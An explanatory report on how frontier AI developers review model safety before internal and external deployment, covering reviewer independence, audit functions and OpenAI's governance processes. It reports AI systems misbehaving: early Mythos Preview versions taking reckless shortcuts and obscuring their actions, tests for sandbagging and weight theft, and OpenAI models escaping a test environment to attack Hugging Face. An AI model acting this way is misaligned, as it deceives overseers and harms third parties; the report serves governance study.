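# Internal safety review of frontier AI releases: its independence and its non-binding first stages

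## What is an internal safety review, and what does it decide?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new one for dangers before customers can use it. They test, for instance, whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, or whether it might act in ways its developers never intended. In an internal safety review, the company's own staff assess whether those risks are acceptable for the model's next use. Outsiders run some of the tests, but Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) that much of the work stays inside the companies.

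A company sets the terms of the review in a safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for, what safeguards those dangers require and who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is one example. OpenAI has a *Preparedness Framework* and also a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. These policies concern very large-scale harm. The risks OpenAI defines for legal purposes include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

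OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model, often before public release. In external deployment, the company makes it available to customers or the public. A company can place an approval gate between stages, which a model may not pass without a recorded decision by a named person or body.

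### One model, from training to release

Suppose a fictional company is training a model called Heron. The steps in this example are simplified from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own reviews.

Engineers save snapshots of Heron at successive points during training, and specialists run evaluations on them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In the simplest kind, the model works through a fixed set of tasks and a program scores the results. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model or bypass its protections. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with the model's help, and evaluators compare their work with what people achieve without it. For tests of dangerous capability, specialists often use a "helpful-only" version, which has no protections against harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the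 model can do.

The specialists then compare the results with a threshold, a level of capability at which the safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

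No test measures such a threshold directly, so developers have to judge from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, gives an example. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make novel chemical or biological weapons, with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. In one trial, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios. All of their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. Anthropic cited this as part of its evidence that the model fell below the threshold. The company also acknowledged that the model had become too capable for many of its most objective tests, so it had to rely on noisy trends and staff impressions. OpenAI also allows for uncertainty.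 It treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

Much of Heron's review depends on judgement, even at this early stage. Specialists in each danger write up their findings, colleagues criticise the draft, and research leaders decide whether training continues and under what containment.

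The next stage is internal deployment. The company wants its engineers to use Heron for writing code and running experiments, which gives the model access to the company's own systems. Reviewers now have to ask whether the model is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend, including over long tasks in which nobody watches each step. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour check at this point. It restricted an early version to a small testing group while staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen lines of testing. They replayed a week of real coding requests, looked for deliberate underperformance on dangerous tasks, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leadership reviewed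 before opening the model to wider use as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools. Anthropic had no such check for earlier models, and staff could use a snapshot as soon as the company judged it ready based on tests during training.

External deployment exposes a model to far more use and to strangers, some of them hostile, so reviewers consider its capabilities and safeguards together. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the chance or size of a harm, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests and answers in real time, a limit on who gets access, or protection of the weights against theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring that risk down. Some residual risk can be acceptable. For example, Anthropic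 put the catastrophic risk from Mythos Preview in the production of known chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible".

Heron's specialists now write up the full evidence, including results from outside testers. Colleagues comment again, and a senior person or committee decides. At Anthropic the findings go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and at OpenAI a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. When Heron releases the model, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, the tests and their results. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the risks of all its models and the safeguards against those risks.

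In Anthropic's review, the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how a new model changes the company's existing risk assessment. A finding of acceptable risk permits a release, but someone must still decide whether to release the model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its abilities in cyberattack, even though it had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The company noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require withholding the model.

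### Why a gate at release comes too late

An internal deployment like Heron's can last for weeks or months, even though no customer uses the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS, puts the period for Mythos Preview at six weeks or more. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. A safety review required only before public release would not have covered any of that period. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in 2023. The outside evaluator METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before release, though OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

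Delaney and colleagues argue that an internal model can be more dangerous than the version later released to the public. It often has access to training infrastructure, security controls and private code. Staff may be using a helpful-only version, and outsiders have had little chance to examine any version. The model could cause harm on its own initiative, or an employee could misuse or steal it. In a risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the example of a model that alters the results of AI safety research, raising the risk of serious harm later.

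As a remedy, Delaney and colleagues propose a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer would write one whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. It would assess whether the model or an employee has the means to do harm, the motive to do it, and the opportunity despite access controls and monitoring. An argument that they lack the means is the most likely to stop holding, because models keep improving. The developer would have to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available systems already pose.

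Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports the worry about timing. Anthropic reports that staff saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, nearly all with early versions, which took reckless shortcuts and sometimes obscured what they had done. A first review in April would have come after most of these incidents. The company found no sign of a hidden goal behind the behaviour and judged the risk manageable. But it conceded that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed those versions internally, and its 24-hour check had missed the most concerning behaviour.

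Some models never reach a release gate. In August, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model, which the company described as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* fears among staff at both companies that unreleased models were too unsafe to release. Withholding such a model keeps it from hostile customers but does not reduce the risks of internal use if staff keep working with it.

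Companies differ in how much review they require for internal deployment. In a late 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, one company said it had no formal requirements for internal deployment, and another said it required the same effort as for external deployment. OpenAI cited extra safeguards for models that reach, or that it expects to reach, its Critical threshold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies its processes to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets round oversight. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use but, as Delaney and colleagues point out, sets no minimum standard for the plan.

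### Advice, delay and veto

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Suppose that two days before Heron's launch, a reviewer discovers that the company's monitoring misses a common kind of attack. Whether anyone holds Heron back depends a great deal on which power the reviewer has.

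If a reviewer can only advise, the decision-maker can launch against her recommendation, which is called an override. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this advisory role under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A power to delay would let her stop the launch temporarily, perhaps until engineers have repaired the monitoring and repeated the test. Anthropic's 24-hour check held back wider use of Mythos Preview in roughly this way, although the company had fixed the length beforehand and the testers could only recommend what should happen afterwards. A company can also impose a wait even if no one objects. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), reported that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier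 model to improve later ones. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Such a wait gives reviewers time to find a problem, but by itself it gives them no say over what happens afterwards.

With a veto, Heron stays where it is until the reviewer withdraws her objection. Proposals for regulation offer clear examples of a veto, though they would give it to somebody outside the company. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), Amodei wants regulators to be able to block commercial releases and internal training or deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts an earlier Anthropic proposal, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, with one that OpenAI published in June 2026, which gives the evaluator no power to block.

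These powers overlap in practice. A delay with no end date works as a veto, and a rule that looks like a veto may depend on advice. For example, OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model with too much residual risk, but this commitment takes effect only once someone determines that the risk is too high, and the Safety Advisory Group's role in that decision is to make a recommendation.

How far a sign-off on Heron can be trusted therefore depends on whether the reviewer was free to object, meaning that she could report the gap in the monitoring without risking her pay, her job or her place on the next review. It also depends on who has to answer her objection and whether anyone can launch Heron without her agreement.

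## What would make an internal review independent?

A company pays its own reviewers, so none of them is wholly independent of it, but some are freer than others from the people whose work they review. In Heron's case, these people are the engineers who trained the model, the managers who want to sell it and the executive who will decide on the launch. Banks and other large companies face the same difficulty when they review their own risks, and many use the Three Lines Model to describe their arrangements.

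### The Three Lines Model

The model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association. It divides risk management into three roles, called lines. People in the first line make and deliver the product, are responsible for its risks, and run the controls that limit those risks. The second line consists of specialists, such as compliance officers, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, a team that examines whether everyone else is managing risk properly and reports to the board of directors.

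Schuett (2024) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* why a board would want internal auditors. Directors from outside the company work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, tells it how far to trust that assessment.

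Several rules protect the auditors. According to the IIA, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets with her without management present. Her team has unrestricted access to the people and data it needs, makes no management decisions, and gives no assurance on work for which it was recently responsible. Second-line specialists have less protection. Their head may report directly to the board, as some financial regulators require, but the IIA still regards such roles as "never fully independent from management" because their advice is part of how management decides.

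The IIA updated this text (IIA, 2020) in 2024 and replaced it on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure survives, and that auditors still have a line to the board and still may not make management decisions. The second line is now less clearly defined. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the new definition covers anyone who provides expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, which includes much of an ordinary company. An information security team, for instance, both runs controls and advises others on theirs.

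### Where an AI safety team sits

AI safety teams can also be in the first line, the second line, or both. Heron's engineers and research leaders are in the first line. A safety team that builds the classifier for blocking dangerous requests is too, because it designs and runs a control. Specialists who only test Heron and criticise its safeguards are in the second line, as is a committee that advises the chief executive on the launch. If one team builds the classifier in spring and judges in summer whether it is good enough, it is reviewing its own work, whatever it is called.

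Neither job takes the team outside management. IIA-Australia's *CAE Roadblocks* (2026) places the first two lines within line management and only internal audit outside it. To join internal audit, Heron's safety specialists would have to answer to the board, stop building safeguards and leave release decisions to others. As of 2024, Schuett knew of no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and companies may have used other names for it.

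A company needs safety specialists close to the work, so their position is not itself a flaw. It becomes a weakness when the board has nobody else to ask whether their advice was sound. An internal auditor could answer that question, but she could not stop Heron, because that decision would belong to management. A reviewer can therefore have either independence or the power to block a release without having the other.

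### The case for internal audit

Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal audit because their risk assessments are difficult to get right and their staff have reasons to be lenient. Heron's evaluations could mislead if the company never tested for a particular ability, or if the results do not carry over from the laboratory to real use. The people developing the model often run the tests during training, and because they want to release it, they may play down a worrying result without realising it. Most tests also record only what a model does, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass. An auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, find out what tests other developers run, and sit in on discussions of the results to question convenient interpretations.

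She could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Keeping a promise to pause when safeguards fall short is very expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. By attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents, she could tell whether the company had applied the rules seriously or only completed the paperwork.

An internal auditor's findings would go to the directors, who are increasingly involved in major safety decisions. Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, after members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. He also suggests that auditors could take reports from whistleblowers, such as an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking in a model and whose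 research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up, though he acknowledges that this is not a typical task for auditors.

Schuett's own caveats weaken the case for internal audit in places. Audits can slow releases. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior managers can also capture an audit team through informal influence, even when it formally reports to the board, so he wants outside assessors as well. The benefits also depend on the individual auditors, and few people know both AI and auditing. Frontier AI has no established audit methods either. The studies he cites in favour of internal audit cover other kinds of company and matters such as fraud and financial performance, so they support a reasonable inference that it would help an AI developer but do not show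 this directly.

### What to audit, and who should do it

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work through the practical choices that Schuett left open, partly with the European Union's code of practice for AI developers in mind. They begin with what to audit. In a model audit, auditors check whether tests reflect how Heron behaves and whether its classifier withstands attack. In an audit of the surrounding systems, they check who can reach the weights, whether monitoring catches misuse and whether staff can contain an incident. In a governance audit, they examine the launch decision, including who approved it, what those people knew and who could override an objection.

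| What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Quickly, as attackers find new ways round its protections | High: scarce specialists and repeated tests | High: the company may have to rerun tests before release |
| Surrounding systems | At a moderate pace, since logging and access controls change more slowly | Medium: ordinary IT and security audit skills carry over | Medium: auditors touch critical infrastructure but usually stay off the release path |
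| Governance | Slowly, since decision rights seldom change | Low: established audit methods and few special tools | Low: extra procedure and reporting |
| All of these together | Slowly, since one layer can make up for a failure in another | High: auditors from several disciplines | Medium: the company can stagger the work |

These ratings are the judgement of Gomez and colleagues, not measurements. Governance audits appear to be good value, and they bear most directly on whether a review was independent, but auditors may find orderly procedures even where the controls don't work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 when attackers exploited vulnerabilities it knew about but had not patched.

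The next choice is who does the auditing. Employees know the company and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. Employees who recently moved from the safety team may be auditing controls they helped design, so they need a cooling-off period. An external firm looks more independent, but it may hope to sell the company other services, and it can do little unless the company shares sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is co-sourcing, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company is responsible for the audit plan and brings in outside specialists for particular audits.

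Any auditor's conclusions depend on the information they can see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, from procedural information, such as internal reports and control designs. They also distinguish operational information, such as staff interviews and incident records, from technical information, such as logs, code and the evaluations themselves. Technical information gives the best assurance but carries the greatest risk of a leak. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it worked mainly from Anthropic's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. A reviewer in this position can test the reasoning but has to take many of the facts on trust.

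Audit frequency is the hardest choice to adapt to AI. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between yearly audits. They consider yearly audits suitable for governance but would audit models more often, especially after an incident. They also propose automated continuous checks, and rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, and even a rapid review could take that long. Internal audit is therefore too slow to approve each new model, but it can examine whether the approval process works.

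### Effective challenge

A yearly audit is little help to a reviewer who finds a fault two days before Heron's launch. She needs to be able to provide what US bank regulators call "effective challenge". Banks use statistical models to make financial estimates, and a faulty model can cost them a great deal. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators, calls for critical analysis by experts with the knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence within the bank to get changes made.

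This version dates from 17 April 2026 and replaces a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. In that letter, the Federal Reserve made effective challenge depend on "incentives, competence, and influence". The new definition lists independence instead of incentives, although the regulators still warn of conflicting incentives between the people who develop a model and those who validate it.

The guidance has no direct force for a company like Heron's. Supervisors will not criticise banks merely for departing from it, and the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope. It is still useful because it treats influence as a requirement for effective challenge. A reviewer may be expert and free to speak, and still fail to provide that challenge if nobody has to act on what she says. The Federal Reserve and its partners also state that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review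 rather than on organisational structure, so a review should not be judged by its organisation chart alone.

### Seven checks

Together, the audit rules, Schuett's worries about incentives and the idea of effective challenge suggest seven questions to ask about any company's review.

1. Reporting line: does the reviewer answer to the board, or to an executive who wants the launch? A direct line lets her go round that executive. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board and the chief audit executive should meet without management at least once a year, and quarterly meetings are a leading practice.

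2. Appointment and removal: who can hire, dismiss or reassign her? For the head of internal audit it is the board. If the executive whose launch she is reviewing can remove her, a line to the board protects her much less.

3. Pay and equity: does she gain if the model goes out on time? A bonus tied to releases is the plainest conflict. Shares create a weaker one, since she has a stake in the company's commercial success even if nobody puts pressure on her.

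4. Access to evidence: can she see the raw results, the incident records and the model itself, or only a summary from the team that built it? The IIA expects boards and managers to give auditors unrestricted access to data, records and staff.

5. Authorship of the tests: who chose the tests, wrote them and interpreted the results? Schuett notes that a separate team may test a model before release using prompts that the developers have not seen. This is better protection against wishful thinking than a test the developers wrote for themselves.

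6. Power after an objection: can she only advise, or can she also delay or veto the launch? If she can only advise, it matters whether the decision-maker has to answer her. An internal auditor might do well on every earlier check and poorly here, since she has no authority over releases.

7. Disclosure of dissent: if the decision-maker overrides her, who finds out? When a board or senior management refuses a condition that the chief audit executive considers essential, the IIA tells her to record the reasons, share them with both and make them available to an external assessor. For a model release, the equivalent would be a written objection and reply that the board reads. Publishing them would go further than the audit standards require.

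Suppose Heron's lead reviewer has full access to the model and wrote her own tests, but reports to the head of research, who sets her bonus and can move her to another project. She passes two checks for independence, and her evidence may be excellent. Yet she has good reason to soften her conclusion, and a reader of the system card could not tell whether she had. Having her report to the board instead would help only if the head of research also lost control of her pay and her post. Counting the checks a reviewer passes can therefore mislead. Written rules may also not reveal the informal influence that worries Schuett, so a company's record of past objections, if public, is better evidence than its policy.

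### What separation costs

Separating reviewers from developers sacrifices some competence. The engineers who trained Heron know most about how to draw out a hidden ability, and an outsider may not know where to look. Gomez and colleagues say external auditors may be able to judge controls on paper but not whether they work in practice. The bank regulators' preference for rigour over structure supports this objection to separation, since an excellent reviewer inside the development team may well find more than a mediocre one who reports to the board.

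A reviewer can be free of the developers' control and still work with them every day. The IIA says that "independence does not imply isolation" and expects regular contact between auditors and managers. Heron's engineers could help design the tests and show how to get the best performance from the model. Someone outside their team would then decide which tests count, add some that the engineers have not seen, read the raw results and write the conclusion. Co-sourcing similarly combines knowledge with independence. A company can also move experts from development into review, as long as they do not assess what they recently built.

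Few companies seem to have made such cooperation work well. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for boards, cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals on whether their organisations coordinate these functions. Only 9% reported mature coordination, and 60% of organisations had not started or were at an early stage. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), by Protecht, which sells risk-management software, adds that safeguards do not remove every concern about people reviewing their own work.

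The delay is harder to avoid, though a reviewer who has followed Heron since its first snapshots will need less time at the end, and governance audits can run outside the release schedule. The Federal Reserve and its partners accept that in urgent cases a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete. They advise the bank to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. That could work for a limited internal trial of Heron, but it is poorly suited to a public release, where the company has much less control over what users do.

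Even with these measures, a reviewer who has the power to delay a launch will sometimes use it. Schuett argues that delay can be in the developer's own interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that a rushed launch can be expensive, but not that waiting is usually more profitable. A company racing a rival may reasonably expect to gain more by launching first, but if it won't accept any delay, its reviewers can only advise.

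## Who reviews and who decides at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, reviewers give advice, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates makes the decision. The company has worked this way since its first Preparedness Framework in 2023. It has since rewritten that framework once, added a second one for regulators, promised another rewrite, and repeatedly changed who does the testing.

### The 2023 framework and the board's committee

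OpenAI adopted the first framework on 18 December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The board had briefly dismissed Altman a month earlier. Under the framework, a dedicated Preparedness team would test the limits of each model, run the evaluations and write the reports. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members came from several parts of the company, would review those reports. Leadership would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

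In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the framework's separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further, but warned that no team of testers can draw out everything that people online will find in a model after release, so the thresholds need a margin for what the testers miss.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman had sat on the original committee, set up that May, but was not on the new one. Together with the full board, the committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

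The committee learns about evaluations mainly from briefings by company leadership, but OpenAI also promised it regular contact with safety and security staff. That contact gives reviewers a second way to raise objections with the directors.

Below the board, the people running safety reviews changed more often than the rules. Aleksander Mądry led the Preparedness team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced in April 2025 that he had left the post some weeks earlier to work on healthcare applications. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had brought all its safety governance under the SAG, which Sandhini Agarwal had by then led for about two months. Several teams now shared the preparedness work, the spokesperson said, which meant that no single team was in charge of producing the evidence that Agarwal's group judged.

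### What the Safety Advisory Group receives

The second version of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the system itself). It concerns only what OpenAI calls severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI deals with political persuasion, for example, through other policies. The framework therefore does not require the SAG to consider every way a model could do considerable damage.

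Suppose OpenAI had built Heron. Before deployment, Heron would undergo automated tests, each with a preset score suggesting that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff would compile the results in a Capabilities Report and note anything that affects how to read them. The SAG could then conclude that Heron had or had not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an evaluation by outsiders. The test scores alone wouldn't settle the group's conclusion, because members also consider how sound the tests were.

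If Heron had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, staff would also have written a Safeguards Report. This report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment and the safeguards against each. It also presents evidence of how well the safeguards work, estimates the remaining risk and notes any missing information. The SAG could then have recommended deployment, asked for more testing of the safeguards, or found them inadequate and proposed stronger ones or a more limited release.

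Two instructions affect how strict the group is likely to be. The first is to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable for a company that releases models often, but it means reviewers consider how disruptive an objection would be before they raise it, instead of leaving that to the executive who decides.

The group must also consider how much risk other companies' models already pose. If a rival released a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

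The SAG has considerable control over what OpenAI examines, though not over its releases. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model. It can also choose when to request a deep dive on a model that may be close to the Critical threshold.

### How leadership can reject the advice

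The SAG's recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk. It also appoints the group's chair and members. The chair, a post that is supposed to rotate, makes any final decisions needed within the group. Members serve for one year and leadership may reappoint them, so a member who objects to a launch might depend on the people she opposed to keep her seat.

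Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by failing to finish its work. This keeps a stalled review from blocking a launch, but it also allows a launch without a recommendation from the SAG. If Heron had reached the High threshold, it would still need adequate safeguards, but leadership could decide for itself that they were adequate.

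OpenAI must halt further development if a model reaches the Critical threshold before the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version contains no such standard, so the rule seems to work as a veto and leave less room for judgement. But like OpenAI's commitment on residual risk, it depends on someone first making a determination, in this case that the model has reached the threshold.

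Under the framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports the SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the policy. For major deployments, the company also promises to publish its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact them and does not promise to reveal whether the SAG disagreed.

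The Safety and Security Committee, which sits above leadership, can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand. A reversal could remove Heron from OpenAI's servers but not undo an attack someone had already carried out with it.

### A second framework for regulators

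When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework changes little about who decides. It refers readers who want details of how the company governs deployment to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that lets leadership reject the SAG's advice.

The framework does add requirements for OpenAI to document why a model's risks are acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this document "as available and appropriate". It isn't clear whether that phrase applies only to the experts or also to the SAG. If it applies to both, OpenAI could write the justification without hearing from the SAG. The framework also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control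 (when people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model) to the risks it covers. OpenAI describes much of its work on measuring these two risks as exploratory.

The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the EU, now also has a formal role overseeing large-scale risks there. Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to this board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

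OpenAI decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework the same way it decides on releases. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The executives the framework is supposed to restrain can therefore rewrite it against the SAG's advice, unless the board steps in.

### Gates before release

Both frameworks focus on deployment, although the Preparedness Framework also covers some powerful agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The process OpenAI described on 18 November 2026 places more emphasis on earlier stages. A model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move from internal to external deployment.

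The first of these gates matters because passing it gives a model much more access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI no longer connects its training environments for frontier models to the live internet. Once a model is deployed internally, staff can let it use more of the internet, the workplace messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring.

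OpenAI requires these reviews but is vague about who conducts them. It states that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI has a sensible reason to write "may", since a company that trains many experimental models would not want to convene a senior committee for each one. But the word also allows OpenAI to move a powerful model into internal use without consulting the SAG.

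OpenAI has also proposed a check during training. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. A model can do harm during such a run, before it reaches either gate.

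Ideally the documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. In a safety case for Heron, staff might have to show that the training environment keeps the model off the internet, that they can stop the run quickly, and that they have explained any earlier misbehaviour. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

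By November, part of the proposal was in effect. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reported that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A system called Control Room tracks these jobs. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model stops producing output at most 35 seconds after a decision to stop its job. Models also stop producing output if Control Room fails.

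This gives OpenAI a quick way to enforce a decision to stop, which a committee's recommendation does not provide, but it does not make the decision more independent. Raj does not report who approves a safety case, and if the approver leads the research project, the requirement is close to self-certification. OpenAI does seem willing to accept slower releases in exchange for the practice, since IT之家 reports that the company expects its safety cases to cause delays.

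### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added a statement from OpenAI on 18 August. A spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

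The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, each covering a subject such as biological risk or cybersecurity. OpenAI's reply fits that description, but the two accounts disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. According to The Next Web, nobody appears to have lost a job.

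Whether anyone still sees all the evidence matters more than the team's name. The Next Web argued that no single team now had a complete view, and that the judgement had passed to people in the teams that ship the product. It also gave the opposing argument that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit with the engineers may spot problems sooner. OpenAI's reply partly answers the first concern, since the specialists share a manager who can compare their findings.

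It is less reassuring on independence. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had moved safety back into research in July, and that the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left at the same time. If Jain answers to someone responsible for building models, the specialists whose evidence reaches the SAG also answer to that person through her. The dispute did not concern the SAG itself, and the formal route from report to recommendation to decision remained in place, but the quality of the SAG's advice is limited by the quality of the reports it receives.

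### The promised rewrite

On the day of that denial, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It said that most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The attack on Hugging Face prompted the rewrite, as did OpenAI's conclusion that Astra, its next model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That conclusion also led OpenAI to pause some work on Astra. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

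Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. This matters for any review, because a safety framework that ties safeguards to measured capability will apply safeguards that are too weak when the measurement is too low. OpenAI now requires closer monitoring during reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing.

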